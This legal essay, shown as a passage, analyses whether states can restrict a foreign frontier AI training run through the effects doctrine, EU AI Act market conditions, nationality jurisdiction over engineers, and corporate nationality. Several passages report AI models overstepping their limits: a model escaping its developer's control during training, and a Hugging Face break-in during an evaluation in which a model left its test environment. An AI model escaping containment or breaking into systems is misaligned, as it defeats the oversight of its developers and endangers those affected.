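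The expected-harm test thus depends on the chance of disaster, which nobody can measure well because there have been no disasters of this kind. The run's expected harm equals the smelter's if that chance is about 1 in 263,000, and the advisers' and the developer's estimates fall on opposite sides of that figure. Any estimate should also include only the risk that the run adds. If other developers would soon train similar models anyway, halting this run might reduce the chance of disaster only from 0.2 to 0.15 per cent, which would save 2,500 expected lives instead of 10,000.

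Counting unlikely disasters has some legal support. Hand, the judge in *Alcoa*, later wrote in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947) that a precaution is due when its burden is less than the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967), a ship's crew had spilled oil that caught fire in Sydney Harbour. The Privy Council, then a final court of appeal for Australia, held the ship's charterers liable although fire had been only a remote possibility, because a reasonable engineer would not have ignored a risk so easy to prevent. Both cases concern what people owe to those they might injure, not which state may make the rules, so a court could accept them and still require a stronger connection for jurisdiction.

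The closest text in international law is the UN International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing transboundary harm. They define risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". But they put the duty to prevent the harm on the state where the activity takes place, and they do not give the threatened state a power to legislate for that activity. The host state might therefore breach its duty by allowing a training run without the threatened state gaining any right to forbid it.

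In *Intel*, the Court found probable effects sufficient for foreseeability and had no reason to decide whether improbable effects could also be sufficient. The regulating state can fairly argue that the question is open, but no jurisdiction case decides it in that state's favour.

The harm must also be direct or immediate, but American appeals courts disagree about what "direct" means. In *United States v LSL Biotechnologies* (2004), which concerned a restriction on selling tomato seeds, one court required the effect to follow as an immediate consequence of the conduct and found a possible delay to innovation too uncertain. In *Minn-Chem v Agrium* (2012), another required only a reasonably close causal link. A decision to release the model would usually come between the training run and a disaster, and so might a criminal's misuse of the model or the theft of its weights.

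*Gencor* supports the regulating state's claim because the court treated the creation of dangerous conditions as an immediate effect. But the companies there would have exploited those conditions themselves. The analogy is strongest for a model that escapes its developer's control during training, when no one else's decision intervenes, and weakest for misuse by third parties years later.

### Attempts and mergers

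Criminal jurisdiction does not always require that harm has already occurred. In *Liangsiriprasert v United States* (1991), defendants in Thailand had conspired to move heroin through Hong Kong to the United States. The Privy Council held that Hong Kong could have tried them even if none of the conspirators had yet done anything there, because the purpose of conspiracy laws is to prevent the planned crime. The *Restatement (Third)* likewise accepted jurisdiction over conduct that "has or is intended to have" substantial effects on a state's territory.

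These rules make up for the missing harm by requiring an intention to cause it. A developer that trained a model to attack the regulating state's power grid would fit them well. An ordinary developer hopes that its model will be safe, and knowing that the model might cause harm is not the same as intending it to. Endangerment offences, such as drunk driving, punish the risk itself and are closer to a halt statute, but states usually apply them only to conduct on their own territory.

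Merger control is a better comparison, because authorities routinely prohibit mergers based on predicted harm, whatever the companies intend. It also gives states a precedent for stopping a foreign project that another state allows. In 2001, the European Commission prohibited the merger of General Electric and Honeywell, both American companies, after American authorities had agreed to allow it with conditions.

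However, merger authorities do not act on chances of 1 in 500. In *CK Telecoms* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission must show that harm to competition is "more likely than not". A state could argue that the required probability should fall as the possible loss grows, since a disaster that kills millions is far worse than a merger that raises prices. That principle is sensible, but adopting it would change the test. Merging companies also usually have large sales in the state that stops them, which gives that state practical leverage that the regulating state in the running example lacks.

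### If the harm would fall on every state

If a training run could cause a worldwide catastrophe, the effects doctrine seems to give every state jurisdiction over it. The same problem arises in climate law. In a 2011 opinion for the EU's Court of Justice on aviation emissions, Advocate General Kokott observed that greenhouse gases can affect every state wherever they are emitted. Li doubts that each ton of carbon dioxide causes direct and foreseeable harm everywhere, or that it would be desirable for any state to regulate emissions anywhere on its own.

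The objection is more serious for a ban than for most rules. If about 190 states could each forbid a training run, the most cautious state would set the limit for everyone, including people who had no say in its laws.

One reply is that overlapping claims of jurisdiction are already lawful and common, and that most states could do little to enforce a ban on a training run abroad. This addresses the practical danger better than the principle, since a developer's staff could still face arrest in dozens of countries for work that is lawful where they live.

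Another reply would limit jurisdiction to states that suffer more than others. The British scholar Michael Akehurst proposed in the 1970s that jurisdiction should depend on where the primary effects occur. This works for a cartel with one main market. But a worldwide catastrophe would affect no state more than the rest, so only the host state and states with some other link could regulate. The odd result is that a state could regulate to prevent a disaster confined to its own territory, but not one that would destroy every country.

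Each state should probably have to show substantial effects on its own territory, with evidence about the particular training run it wants to stop. A general fear of AI would not support its claim. Many states might still qualify, since losses elsewhere would not count against them.

Courts have so far tended to avoid the issue by basing jurisdiction on a connection to their own territory. In *Pakootas v Teck Cominco*, a Canadian smelter about 10 miles from the border had discharged waste into the Columbia River, which carried it into the United States. The district court relied on the harmful effects in the United States, but in 2006 the appeals court treated the case as purely domestic because the waste had come to rest there. Similarly, in the aviation case, the EU's court held that the EU could charge for emissions over the whole flight because the aircraft used its airports. Other states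 objected so strongly that the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from countries outside Europe. This history suggests that a state claiming jurisdiction over a training run on the basis of global harm should expect protests, though it does not prove that such jurisdiction is unlawful.

### The nationality of the victims

The passive personality principle would let the regulating state act because the victims are its citizens, wherever they are when the harm occurs. States once strongly opposed it. The United States protested in 1886 when Mexico arrested Cutting, an American, for allegedly libelling a Mexican in a Texas newspaper. Scher-Zagier recounts that when France adopted the principle without limits, its justice minister called it "manifest imperialism that is difficult to justify" in 1989. Li finds that states now largely accept it, although its exact scope is unclear.

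The main objection to passive personality jurisdiction is that offenders often cannot know their victims' nationality and so cannot know which laws apply to them. This objection is weaker against a frontier developer, which could foresee that a worldwide disaster would harm citizens of the regulating state. But passive personality applies to conduct that injures people, and the training run in the running example has injured no one. A state that followed German law would also generally require that the act be a crime where it takes place, and the host state allows the training. Passive personality would matter mostly after a disaster, for citizens who were abroad when it harmed them.

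## Market access: conditions on selling a model trained abroad

The regulating state also controls what people may sell on its territory, so without regulating the foreign training run itself, it could forbid the sale of the finished model at home unless the developer had met certain conditions during training. States already regulate other products this way. California forbids the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected the producers' argument that the law was invalid because of its effects outside California. That decision concerned the US Constitution, but lawyers debate the same question under international law.

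The legal scholar Joanne Scott named the technique "territorial extension" in a 2014 article on EU law. She calls a law extraterritorial if it imposes duties on someone with no relevant territorial connection to the state. In territorial extension, such a connection exists, often a sale, but officials must look at conduct or circumstances abroad to decide whether the seller has complied. If her distinction is right, a ban on selling certain models needs only ordinary territorial jurisdiction.

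Defenders of such rules add that a state could close its market altogether, and that developers who dislike the conditions can sell elsewhere. Critics reply that nobody can realistically give up a very large market, so the condition governs conduct abroad even if it formally applies only to sales. Both sides have a point, and much depends on how closely the condition relates to the sale. Requiring developers to test a model for dangerous abilities protects its users. A computation limit is a cruder safeguard, but computation is at least a rough guide to what the model can do. The link to the sale is weakest if the state mainly fears that the model will escape during training, since that danger is the same whether or not anyone sells the model.

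World Trade Organization law limits these conditions too. The *Shrimp* dispute concerned a United States ban on shrimp from countries that did not require their fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that such a measure could be justified in principle but found that the United States had applied it in a discriminatory way. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld a more flexible version. A halt statute that applied the same limit to domestic and foreign developers would be easier to defend than the first American measure.

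### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act is the most developed example of conditions on market access for AI. Article 2 covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems if the systems' output "is used in the Union".

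*Where EU digital law stops* (Schrepel, 2026) illustrates the output rule with a California company that sells résumé-screening software to an employer in Texas. If the employer uses the software's scores to fill a job in its Paris office, the company falls under the Act, although it has sold nothing in Europe. The rule refers to AI systems, meaning working applications, and does not mention general-purpose models, so it would be a weak basis for imposing the duties on model developers.

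Schrepel counted 273 rules on scope in 34 EU digital laws. The largest group, 72 rules, consists of exclusions. Twenty of the 34 laws reach companies with no establishment in the EU, whereas none of the five adopted between 2000 and 2015 did. Twelve of the 34 require a foreign company to keep a representative inside the EU. The AI Act requires this of most foreign developers of general-purpose models, which gives the regulator someone on its own territory to deal with. These counts do not measure how often anyone enforces the laws abroad.

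Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act (2024) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before that point. Taken alone, these provisions would put a training run outside the Act.

### Duties that reach back into training

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of such a model must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft. The Commission considers development itself a possible source of risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that the model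 will meet it.

A large run would pass this threshold quickly. If 100,000 H100 chips each perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they reach 10^25 operations in about 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. A developer planning such a run knows in advance that it will cross the threshold. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a summary of the Commission's guidelines, confirms that notice may be due before training ends and that the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its first large pre-training run.

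These duties are hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), unless they depend on a sale that the developer has made or plans to make. On that reading, a developer who intends to enter the EU market must prepare during training, and the Commission can later examine what it did. A developer who never enters has none of these duties. The wording of the Commission's guidelines fits this reading, because it describes the duty to notify as covering models "to be placed on the EU market". But the guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has yet to rule on the question.

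### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Office can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines. A fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Office began by asking for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because his firm represents model developers before the Office. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release,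 and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These powers govern whether a model is available on the market, and a recall would not oblige a developer to stop training. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a company could also respond to a restriction by saying it had shut down the model and was using another (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). He suggested that the Office might instead require safeguards, such as limits on a model's internet access, until the developer had fixed the problem.

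The break-in at Hugging Face in July, during an OpenAI evaluation, raised the question of whether the Act applies to models being tested. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. The official said the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

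This reading is hard to find in the text. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape is an accident. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the Commission would still have to show that the developer fell under Article 2(1). The official's test would in effect apply the Act on the basis of harm in the EU instead of sale there, which brings the rule closer to the effects doctrine and its requirements of directness and foreseeability.

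Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* mentions experts who think the Act does not apply to these incidents. By mid-October the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models in the EU and have signed its code of practice for general-purpose models, so they have reasons to cooperate that a developer with no European business would lack.

### Copyright and the place of training

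Copyright law has already had to deal with training abroad. In *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI*, Poesen explains that the starting point in the EU is that a rightholder can claim protection under a country's law only for copying that took place there. If a developer downloads and stores protected works on servers in another country, that country's law decides whether the copying was lawful. The developer can then sell the finished model in countries where the same copying would have been unlawful.

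In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided by the English High Court in November 2025, the photo agency Getty accused Stability AI of copying its images without permission to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to *Location Is All You Need* (Rättzén 2024), Stability's defence was that the processing and hosting behind the model had taken place outside the United Kingdom. Getty dropped the training claim during the trial because it had no evidence that any training had happened in the country.

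Getty kept another claim, which works as a market condition. British law restricts the import of an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. The judge accepted that an article could be intangible, such as a downloadable model. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store or reproduce the images. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. A week after her judgment, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of memorised song lyrics, so courts may well disagree about other models.

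The British rule depends on what the imported product contains, while patent law has a rule that depends on how the product was made. Under the WTO's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, the owner of a patented process can stop others from importing a product obtained directly by that process. Rättzén recommends comparing AI training to this rule and suggests that states revise the copyright treaties to match. A ban on selling any model from an unlicensed run would resemble the patent rule, and the state would not have to find a trace of the run in the weights. It would still need evidence of how much computation the developer had used, which the developer's documents could provide if the state required them as a condition of sale.

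Article 53(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Recital 106, in the Act's preamble, adds that this applies wherever the copying for training took place. Some scholars conclude that the EU has extended its copyright law to training abroad. As Poesen recounts their argument, a duty to have a policy would be pointless if the developer did not have to comply with the law itself. Poesen disagrees, arguing that the article requires only a policy and leaves the territorial scope of copyright law unchanged. His reading is probably safer, since a recital can help to interpret an EU law but cannot create a duty that its articles lack.

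The policy arguments are more evenly balanced. Rättzén observes that if no country extended its laws to training abroad, models trained under strict and lenient laws would compete in the same market. But if many countries did, one act of training might have to satisfy all their laws, and he doubts that this respects other states' sovereignty. Brazil has indicated that it may follow the EU. Shemtov (2026), in *Against Extraterritorial Reach*, urges the United Kingdom not to do so, arguing that it would discourage investment and limit access to advanced models, and that market conditions of this kind have an uncertain legal basis.

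A developer can satisfy several copyright laws at once by obeying the strictest, for instance by leaving the works of everyone who objects out of its training data. It could also satisfy several computation limits by obeying the lowest, but then it could not train the frontier model. A halt condition therefore interferes more with the host state's choice than a copyright condition does.

### The Brussels effect, forecast and since

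Conditions on one market can change behaviour elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the EU's influence of this kind the "Brussels effect". Companies often find it cheaper to follow EU standards worldwide than to make two versions of a product. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, August 2022), published two years before the AI Act became law, forecast that parts of the Act would lead companies to sell some EU-compliant products outside the EU and lead other governments to copy some of the rules. The paper was more cautious about what developers now call general-purpose models, which the draft Act did not yet regulate specifically.

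The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) groups later laws in South Korea and Vietnam, and proposals in Canada and Brazil, with the Act because they regulate AI as a matter of product safety. This similarity does not prove that the EU caused them, however, and Canada's 2022 bill lapsed in January 2025. The EU has also retreated a little through its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which simplified the Act and postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

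There is less evidence that developers now follow EU rules everywhere. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code of practice, but that does not show that either company changed how it trains models for other markets. Meta instead used its licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, to withhold rights to the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, while allowing people there to use products that others had built with them.

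If a state objected to a model's training data, making a separate version for that state would be expensive, because the developer might have to train the whole model again. A separate version would be much cheaper under a computation limit, because the developer could sell a smaller model in the regulating state and its largest one everywhere else. To prevent this, the state could bar any company that exceeds the limit from selling anything in its market. That would put more pressure on the developer, but the ban would also cover products that comply with the rule, and its connection to the foreign training run would be harder to defend.

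### A developer that does not sell

A condition on sales does not yet apply to the developer in the running example. The regulating state can only warn it that the finished model cannot be sold there. Suppose the run costs $4 billion and the developer expects $10 billion in worldwide revenue from the model. Losing one country's customers would make the run unprofitable only if that country accounted for more than $6 billion, or 60 per cent, of the expected revenue. Few states have that large a share, though several that adopted the same rule might reach it together.

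The timing of the warning also matters, because a developer that has finished training has already spent the $4 billion and will sell wherever it can. A fine on the EU's scale would add little deterrence. The maximum is the greater of €15 million and 3 per cent of turnover, so a developer with no sales would face at most €15 million.

**Internal use.** The developer might use the model only inside the company, for example to write software or to help build the next model. The European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the model is used in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A similar rule would cover an unsold model used in processes essential to a service the developer sold in the regulating state. Use purely for research is much harder to cover.

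Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four readings of Article 2(1) that would include internal use and tests them against the research exclusions. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is outside the Act, and notes that an internal research model played the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. But showing that the Act covers some internal use does not show that it covers training.

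The developer's structure may also connect it to the regulating state. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model goes on the market when its developer first supplies it to a company in the EU that builds it into an AI system. If the regulating state had a similar rule, the developer could trigger it by giving its 60 per cent parent a copy for that purpose, provided the supply was commercial. The 20 employees who work in the state could also bring the model's output there by using it for their work, although an exclusion like Article 2(8) would probably protect them while they were only developing the model.

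**Releasing the weights.** If the developer published the weights for free download, the state would have a clearer legal claim but much less control. The Commission treats uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market, and the Act's open-source exemptions do not remove the duties for models with systemic risk. A licence that excluded users in the regulating state, like Meta's for the EU, would help the developer argue that it had never entered that market, but anyone could still download a copy from elsewhere. A recall order would do little, because neither the developer nor the state could retrieve copies already downloaded.

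## Nationality: citizens who work on AI training abroad

Eighty of the developer's 200 staff are citizens of the regulating state. A state may apply its law to its own nationals anywhere in the world, so it can regulate these employees even if the developer never sells its model. Other governments hardly ever object to this use of jurisdiction. The Harvard draft convention, published with a commentary as *Jurisdiction with Respect to Crime* (Dickinson and colleagues, 1935), gives a state jurisdiction over any crime committed abroad by someone who was its national at the time, or who is its national when prosecuted. The drafters called the principle "universally conceded". The reasons they collected include a citizen's duty of allegiance in return for protection abroad, and the risk that some crimes would go unpunished because many states refuse to extradite their own people. Section 410 of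 the *Restatement (Fourth)* recognises the same authority.

The standard American case is *Blackmer v United States* (1932). Harry Blackmer, an American who had moved to France in 1924, ignored two subpoenas to testify at a criminal trial in Washington. The trial court fined him $30,000 for each and collected the money from property it had seized in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the fines because Blackmer still owed allegiance to the United States, and it held that his duties as a citizen raised "no question of international law". American officials respected the limit on enforcement abroad, since they only delivered papers in France, but the subpoenas and fines did not get Blackmer to testify.

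Residence is a weaker basis for jurisdiction than citizenship. The Harvard drafters knew that a few states, such as Denmark and Norway, prosecuted resident foreigners for crimes committed elsewhere, but they rejected residence as a general basis. Practice has since broadened. The Transnational Litigation Blog describes the nationality basis as covering residents too, and the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act applies to both citizens and residents. Residence probably suffices for someone who still lives in the regulating state and travels for work. It would be hard to use against a former resident who has moved to the host state, because the link ends when the residence does.

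### Existing laws on dangerous work abroad

Several states already restrict what their people may do for foreign weapons programmes or in sensitive research.

| Law | What it forbids | Who must obey | Maximum prison term | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules, section 744.6 | Unlicensed help with certain weapons, military intelligence and Chinese chip plants | Citizens, permanent residents, some refugees, US companies | 20 years | Employers withdrew staff in 2022; no well-known prosecution of a chip engineer |
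| US nuclear rules, Part 810 | Unauthorised help in producing plutonium or enriched uranium abroad | People and companies under US jurisdiction | 10 years, or life if the aim was to harm the US or benefit a foreign nation | A conviction in 2017 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Making, holding, transferring or using chemical weapons, or helping others to | Nationals everywhere, through each state's criminal law | Set by each state; life in the UK | Prosecutions for acts abroad are rare |
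| German Stem Cell Act, before 2008 | Unlicensed import or use of human embryonic stem cells | People acting in Germany, and German officials on duty abroad | 3 years | No known conviction for work abroad |

Part 810 of the US energy regulations covers much civilian nuclear work, since ordinary reactors produce plutonium. The Department of Energy authorises most help to approved countries in advance and decides other cases individually. In 2017 a federal court in Tennessee sentenced Szuhsiung Ho, a naturalised American engineer, to two years in prison for recruiting American experts to help a Chinese state nuclear company without authorisation. Ho ran his business from Delaware, so the United States could have based jurisdiction on territory as well as nationality.

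Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to exercise nationality jurisdiction by extending its criminal law to prohibited acts by its nationals anywhere. In the best-known prosecution of this kind, Dutch courts relied on war crimes law instead, convicting Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, of complicity for selling Iraq the ingredients of mustard gas in the 1980s. The Convention is a strong precedent for treating some technical work as forbidden everywhere, but nearly every state has joined it, so a chemist seldom has to choose between two countries' laws. If only one state adopted a halt statute, its citizens working abroad would face that choice.

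Nationality also mattered in the German stem cell dispute. German law usually punishes citizens for acts abroad only if the act is also a crime there. That condition does not apply to public officials acting in connection with their duties, and many German university scientists are officials. A professor visiting a foreign laboratory could therefore face a legal risk that a privately employed colleague in the same laboratory did not.

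### American engineers and Chinese chip plants

Section 744.6 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, is the closest existing model for a ban on AI work abroad. By 2011 an earlier version already restricted Americans' help with nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. In 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined "support" to include performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist a listed use.

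In October 2022 BIS extended the rule to China's advanced chip plants. Americans needed a licence to supply or service equipment for those plants even if American export law did not otherwise control it. Their citizenship gave the United States a basis for jurisdiction even when the equipment was Dutch or Chinese.

Employers reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and American toolmakers pulled engineers out of Yangtze Memory, a Chinese chipmaker. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens among senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, who had to decide whether to stay in their jobs. Nobody had been prosecuted, but employers acted because of the threat of up to 20 years in prison and because their lawyers did not want to test the limits of the law.

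After complaints about the rule's breadth, BIS narrowed it in October 2023 with revisions that include *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The current text covers authorising shipments, making deliveries and servicing the equipment, but not clerical work. It also exempts individuals employed by companies based in the United States or in listed friendly countries, unless a company based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country owns a majority of the employer. An American at ASML may therefore do work that an American at a Chinese toolmaker may do only with a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. The exemption spares allied companies, but it also makes the rule depend partly on who the employer is as well as on how dangerous the work is.

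### The 2025 guidance on AI training

In May 2025, BIS (2025) stated that Americans may need a licence for any service or employment that they know may help train AI models for companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement applies only if they also know that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The size of the training run does not matter, so an engineer could help train a very large Chinese model for ordinary commercial use without breaching this guidance, but could breach it by helping with a small model for weapons design.

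The statement is guidance, not a regulation, though Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* points out that it gives companies the "knowledge" that can trigger a licence requirement. By August 2026 BIS had not written AI training into section 744.6, so any prosecution would have to rely on the older prohibitions. According to WilmerHale, the remote access rule of November 2026 puts its new duties on those who supply or hold the chips, not on the engineers who use them. There is no well-known case against an individual under the guidance.

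The closest case so far involved hacking. In 2021 two Americans and a former American, who had all worked for the US military or intelligence agencies, agreed to pay $1.685 million to resolve criminal charges over their work for a company in the United Arab Emirates. Prosecutors treated their help with its hacking operations as an unlicensed defence service. The case suggests that skilled computer work for a foreign employer can fall under a nationality rule even when the worker ships nothing.

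### A ban on the 80 citizens

Suppose the halt statute forbids citizens to work knowingly on a training run above the limit, wherever it takes place. The 20 citizens who work from the regulating state are already subject to its territorial jurisdiction, so the ban matters mainly for the 60 abroad. It does not cover their 120 foreign colleagues. Belgium and France claimed jurisdiction over foreigners who took part in their citizens' crimes abroad, but Dickinson and colleagues thought international practice did not support the claim.

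If the 80 obey, the effect depends on which jobs they hold. Suppose 30 people operate the run daily. If 24 of them are citizens, six are left and the run probably stops for a while. If only five are citizens, it continues. In either case the developer will want replacements quickly. If three-quarters of the $4 billion cost pays for machines over a 100-day run, each idle day wastes $30 million, and a 30-day gap wastes $900 million.

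Citizens could also obey the law without leaving the company, by taking over other projects so that their foreign colleagues can work on the training run. The regulating state could prevent this by forbidding its citizens to hold any job with a developer that exceeds the limit, but it would then be punishing cooks and accountants, and it would have a weak case for treating their work as dangerous.

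If these citizens resign, the developer loses their judgement and experience, which may be considerable, but it keeps the code, the notes and whatever they have already taught others. A resignation in the last weeks of training would probably make little difference.

**If they change citizenship,** their former state can still prosecute them for work they did as citizens. Under the Harvard rule, someone who gives up citizenship on day 60 of a 100-day run remains liable for the first 60 days of work but not for the other 40. If she later regains her citizenship, Article 5 would allow a prosecution for all 100 days, because she would again be a national when prosecuted.

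Changing citizenship takes some effort. An American normally has to renounce in person before a US consular officer abroad. The 1961 convention on reducing statelessness bars its parties from letting a renunciation take effect unless the person has or acquires another nationality, so an employee with only one would need the host state to grant another. A government that wants the project could do so quickly. There is a precedent in the chip industry. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, was an American citizen in 2022, and the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese.

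Daniel Duggan's case shows that a person who gives up their citizenship can still face charges over alleged earlier conduct. The United States accuses Duggan, a former US Marine pilot, of training Chinese military pilots in South Africa between 2010 and 2012. He has since given up his American citizenship and is now an Australian citizen. He denies the charges, but Australia's attorney-general approved his extradition in December 2024.

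Some employees might defy the ban. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so the host state would have little reason to hand them over. The regulating state could seize what they own at home, as in *Blackmer*, or wait for them to return. Virgil Griffith, an American living in Singapore, gave a talk on cryptocurrency in North Korea in 2019, and FBI agents arrested him at Los Angeles airport later that year. He received a 63-month prison sentence.

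Fines alone would be a poor deterrent, because the developer could pay each of the 80 citizens $1 million for a total of $80 million, less than the cost of three idle days. It is harder to compensate people for the prospect of never safely going home, at least if they have parents or children there.

### Objections to the ban

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, including their own. A ban on certain work is different from a ban on travel, such as the exit ban that China reportedly placed on the founders of Manus, an AI start-up. Citizens barred only from frontier training could still live in the host state and work on smaller models. But for a specialist in very large training runs, the freedom to move may mean little without the freedom to do that work. The Covenant allows restrictions that are necessary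 for national security, but the UN Human Rights Committee has said that merely knowing state secrets does not justify stopping someone from leaving. A state would therefore probably have to show why this particular work is dangerous, and a narrow ban would be much easier to defend than a general ban on working for foreign AI companies.

Another objection is that the work is lawful where they do it. Many of the criminal codes that the Harvard drafters surveyed punished citizens for acts abroad only if those acts were also crimes where they were committed. The drafters regarded this as a sensible policy that each state was free to adopt, not as a limit in international law. Some states dispense with it. Norway, for example, has forbidden its citizens to buy sex abroad since 2009, even where it is legal. The usual complaint about extraterritorial law, that people cannot know which rules apply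 to them, is also weak here, since citizens know their own nationality. It has more force for someone who left the country as an infant and has never voted there.

Dual nationals have a better complaint. In *Perkins v Elg* (1939), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that one person may hold two nationalities because each country decides who its citizens are. Under the Harvard draft, either state may then prosecute. Suppose 25 of the 80 are also citizens of the host state, which orders them to keep working on a project it considers vital. Article 14 of the draft protects foreigners from punishment for acts that the local law required, but it does not protect nationals, so the 25 could face two valid but conflicting orders. According to the draft, denying them this protection might give the other state grounds for a claim. An exception for compelled work seems fair, although a host state could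 abuse it by ordering everyone to stay.

Some of the 80 may have no comparable employer to go to, especially if the regulating state has halted frontier training at home. The American chip rule was easier on staff of allied companies than on Americans whose careers were in China. A state could soften the effect with a notice period, licences for safety work, or compensation. German law offers a model for compensation. An employer there can enforce a non-compete clause for up to two years, but only if it pays the former employee at least half of their previous salary. If the 80 earn $500,000 each, half pay for two years would cost the regulating state $40 million.

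Governments have also paid scientists not to take dangerous work. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, founded by the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia, funded civilian projects for tens of thousands of former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. AI engineers are more expensive, and a private developer can outbid a government programme. But a similar offer would probably persuade some people whom a prosecutor could not reach, and it would make the ban fairer to those who obeyed it.

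## Nationality of companies that reincorporate or move their seat

A state may regulate its own companies abroad, as it may regulate its own citizens there, and the developer in the running example was once a company of the regulating state. But a company can change its nationality more easily than a person can, often by registering in another country and transferring its business there. States also disagree about what determines a company's nationality, so the developer may have lost the regulating state's nationality under one test but kept it under another.

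### Three tests and three moves

The simplest test gives a company the nationality of the state where it is incorporated, which anyone can check in a register. The United States and the United Kingdom use this test for most purposes.

France and Germany have traditionally looked instead to the company's seat, the place from which its directors actually run it. EU law, however, has made them recognise companies registered in other member states. The House of Lords used a similar idea in a 1906 tax case. De Beers was registered and mined diamonds in South Africa, but the court treated it as resident in the United Kingdom because its directors made the main decisions in London. A developer with a data centre in one country and a board in another would be in a similar position. The test is harder to apply if the directors live in several countries and meet by video.

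The control test depends on who owns the company. It is common in wartime, when a local registration can hide an enemy business. In *Daimler v Continental Tyre* (1916), the House of Lords took the view that a company registered in England could have enemy character because Germans held all but one of its 25,000 shares. The 2024 American law that forced a sale of TikTok combines the tests. Besides naming TikTok's parent, ByteDance, it covers certain apps of companies headquartered or incorporated in China, and of companies in which people or firms from there hold at least 20 per cent. An analysis published by the legal directory Chambers notes that ByteDance is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so a test of incorporation alone would not have covered it. After the January 2026 reorganisation, ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent of the American business.

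Suppose the developer in the running example leaves the regulating state in stages.

| Stage | Incorporation test | Seat test | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is still in the regulating state | Regulating state | Regulating state | Regulating state |
| The developer reincorporates in the host state | Host state | Regulating state | Regulating state |
| Its managers move there too | Host state | Host state | Regulating state |
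| The parent sells its 60% to a host-state company | Host state | Host state | Host state |

If the parent sold its stake to a company in a third country, the control test would give that country a claim. If it sold the stake to many small investors around the world, the test might give no clear answer.

A legislature can also write its law to keep treating a company as domestic after it moves abroad. Under a 2004 American tax rule, a foreign company that takes over an American one is taxed as American if the American company's former shareholders own at least 80 per cent of the foreign company and the group has no substantial business in its new country. A copy of this rule would not cover the developer, which has a very large business in its new country. The regulating state could leave out that exception, but it would have to show that a past incorporation is a genuine connection to a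 present training run. Its best argument is that the developer left after the halt statute passed, apparently to avoid it.

### What *Barcelona Traction* decided

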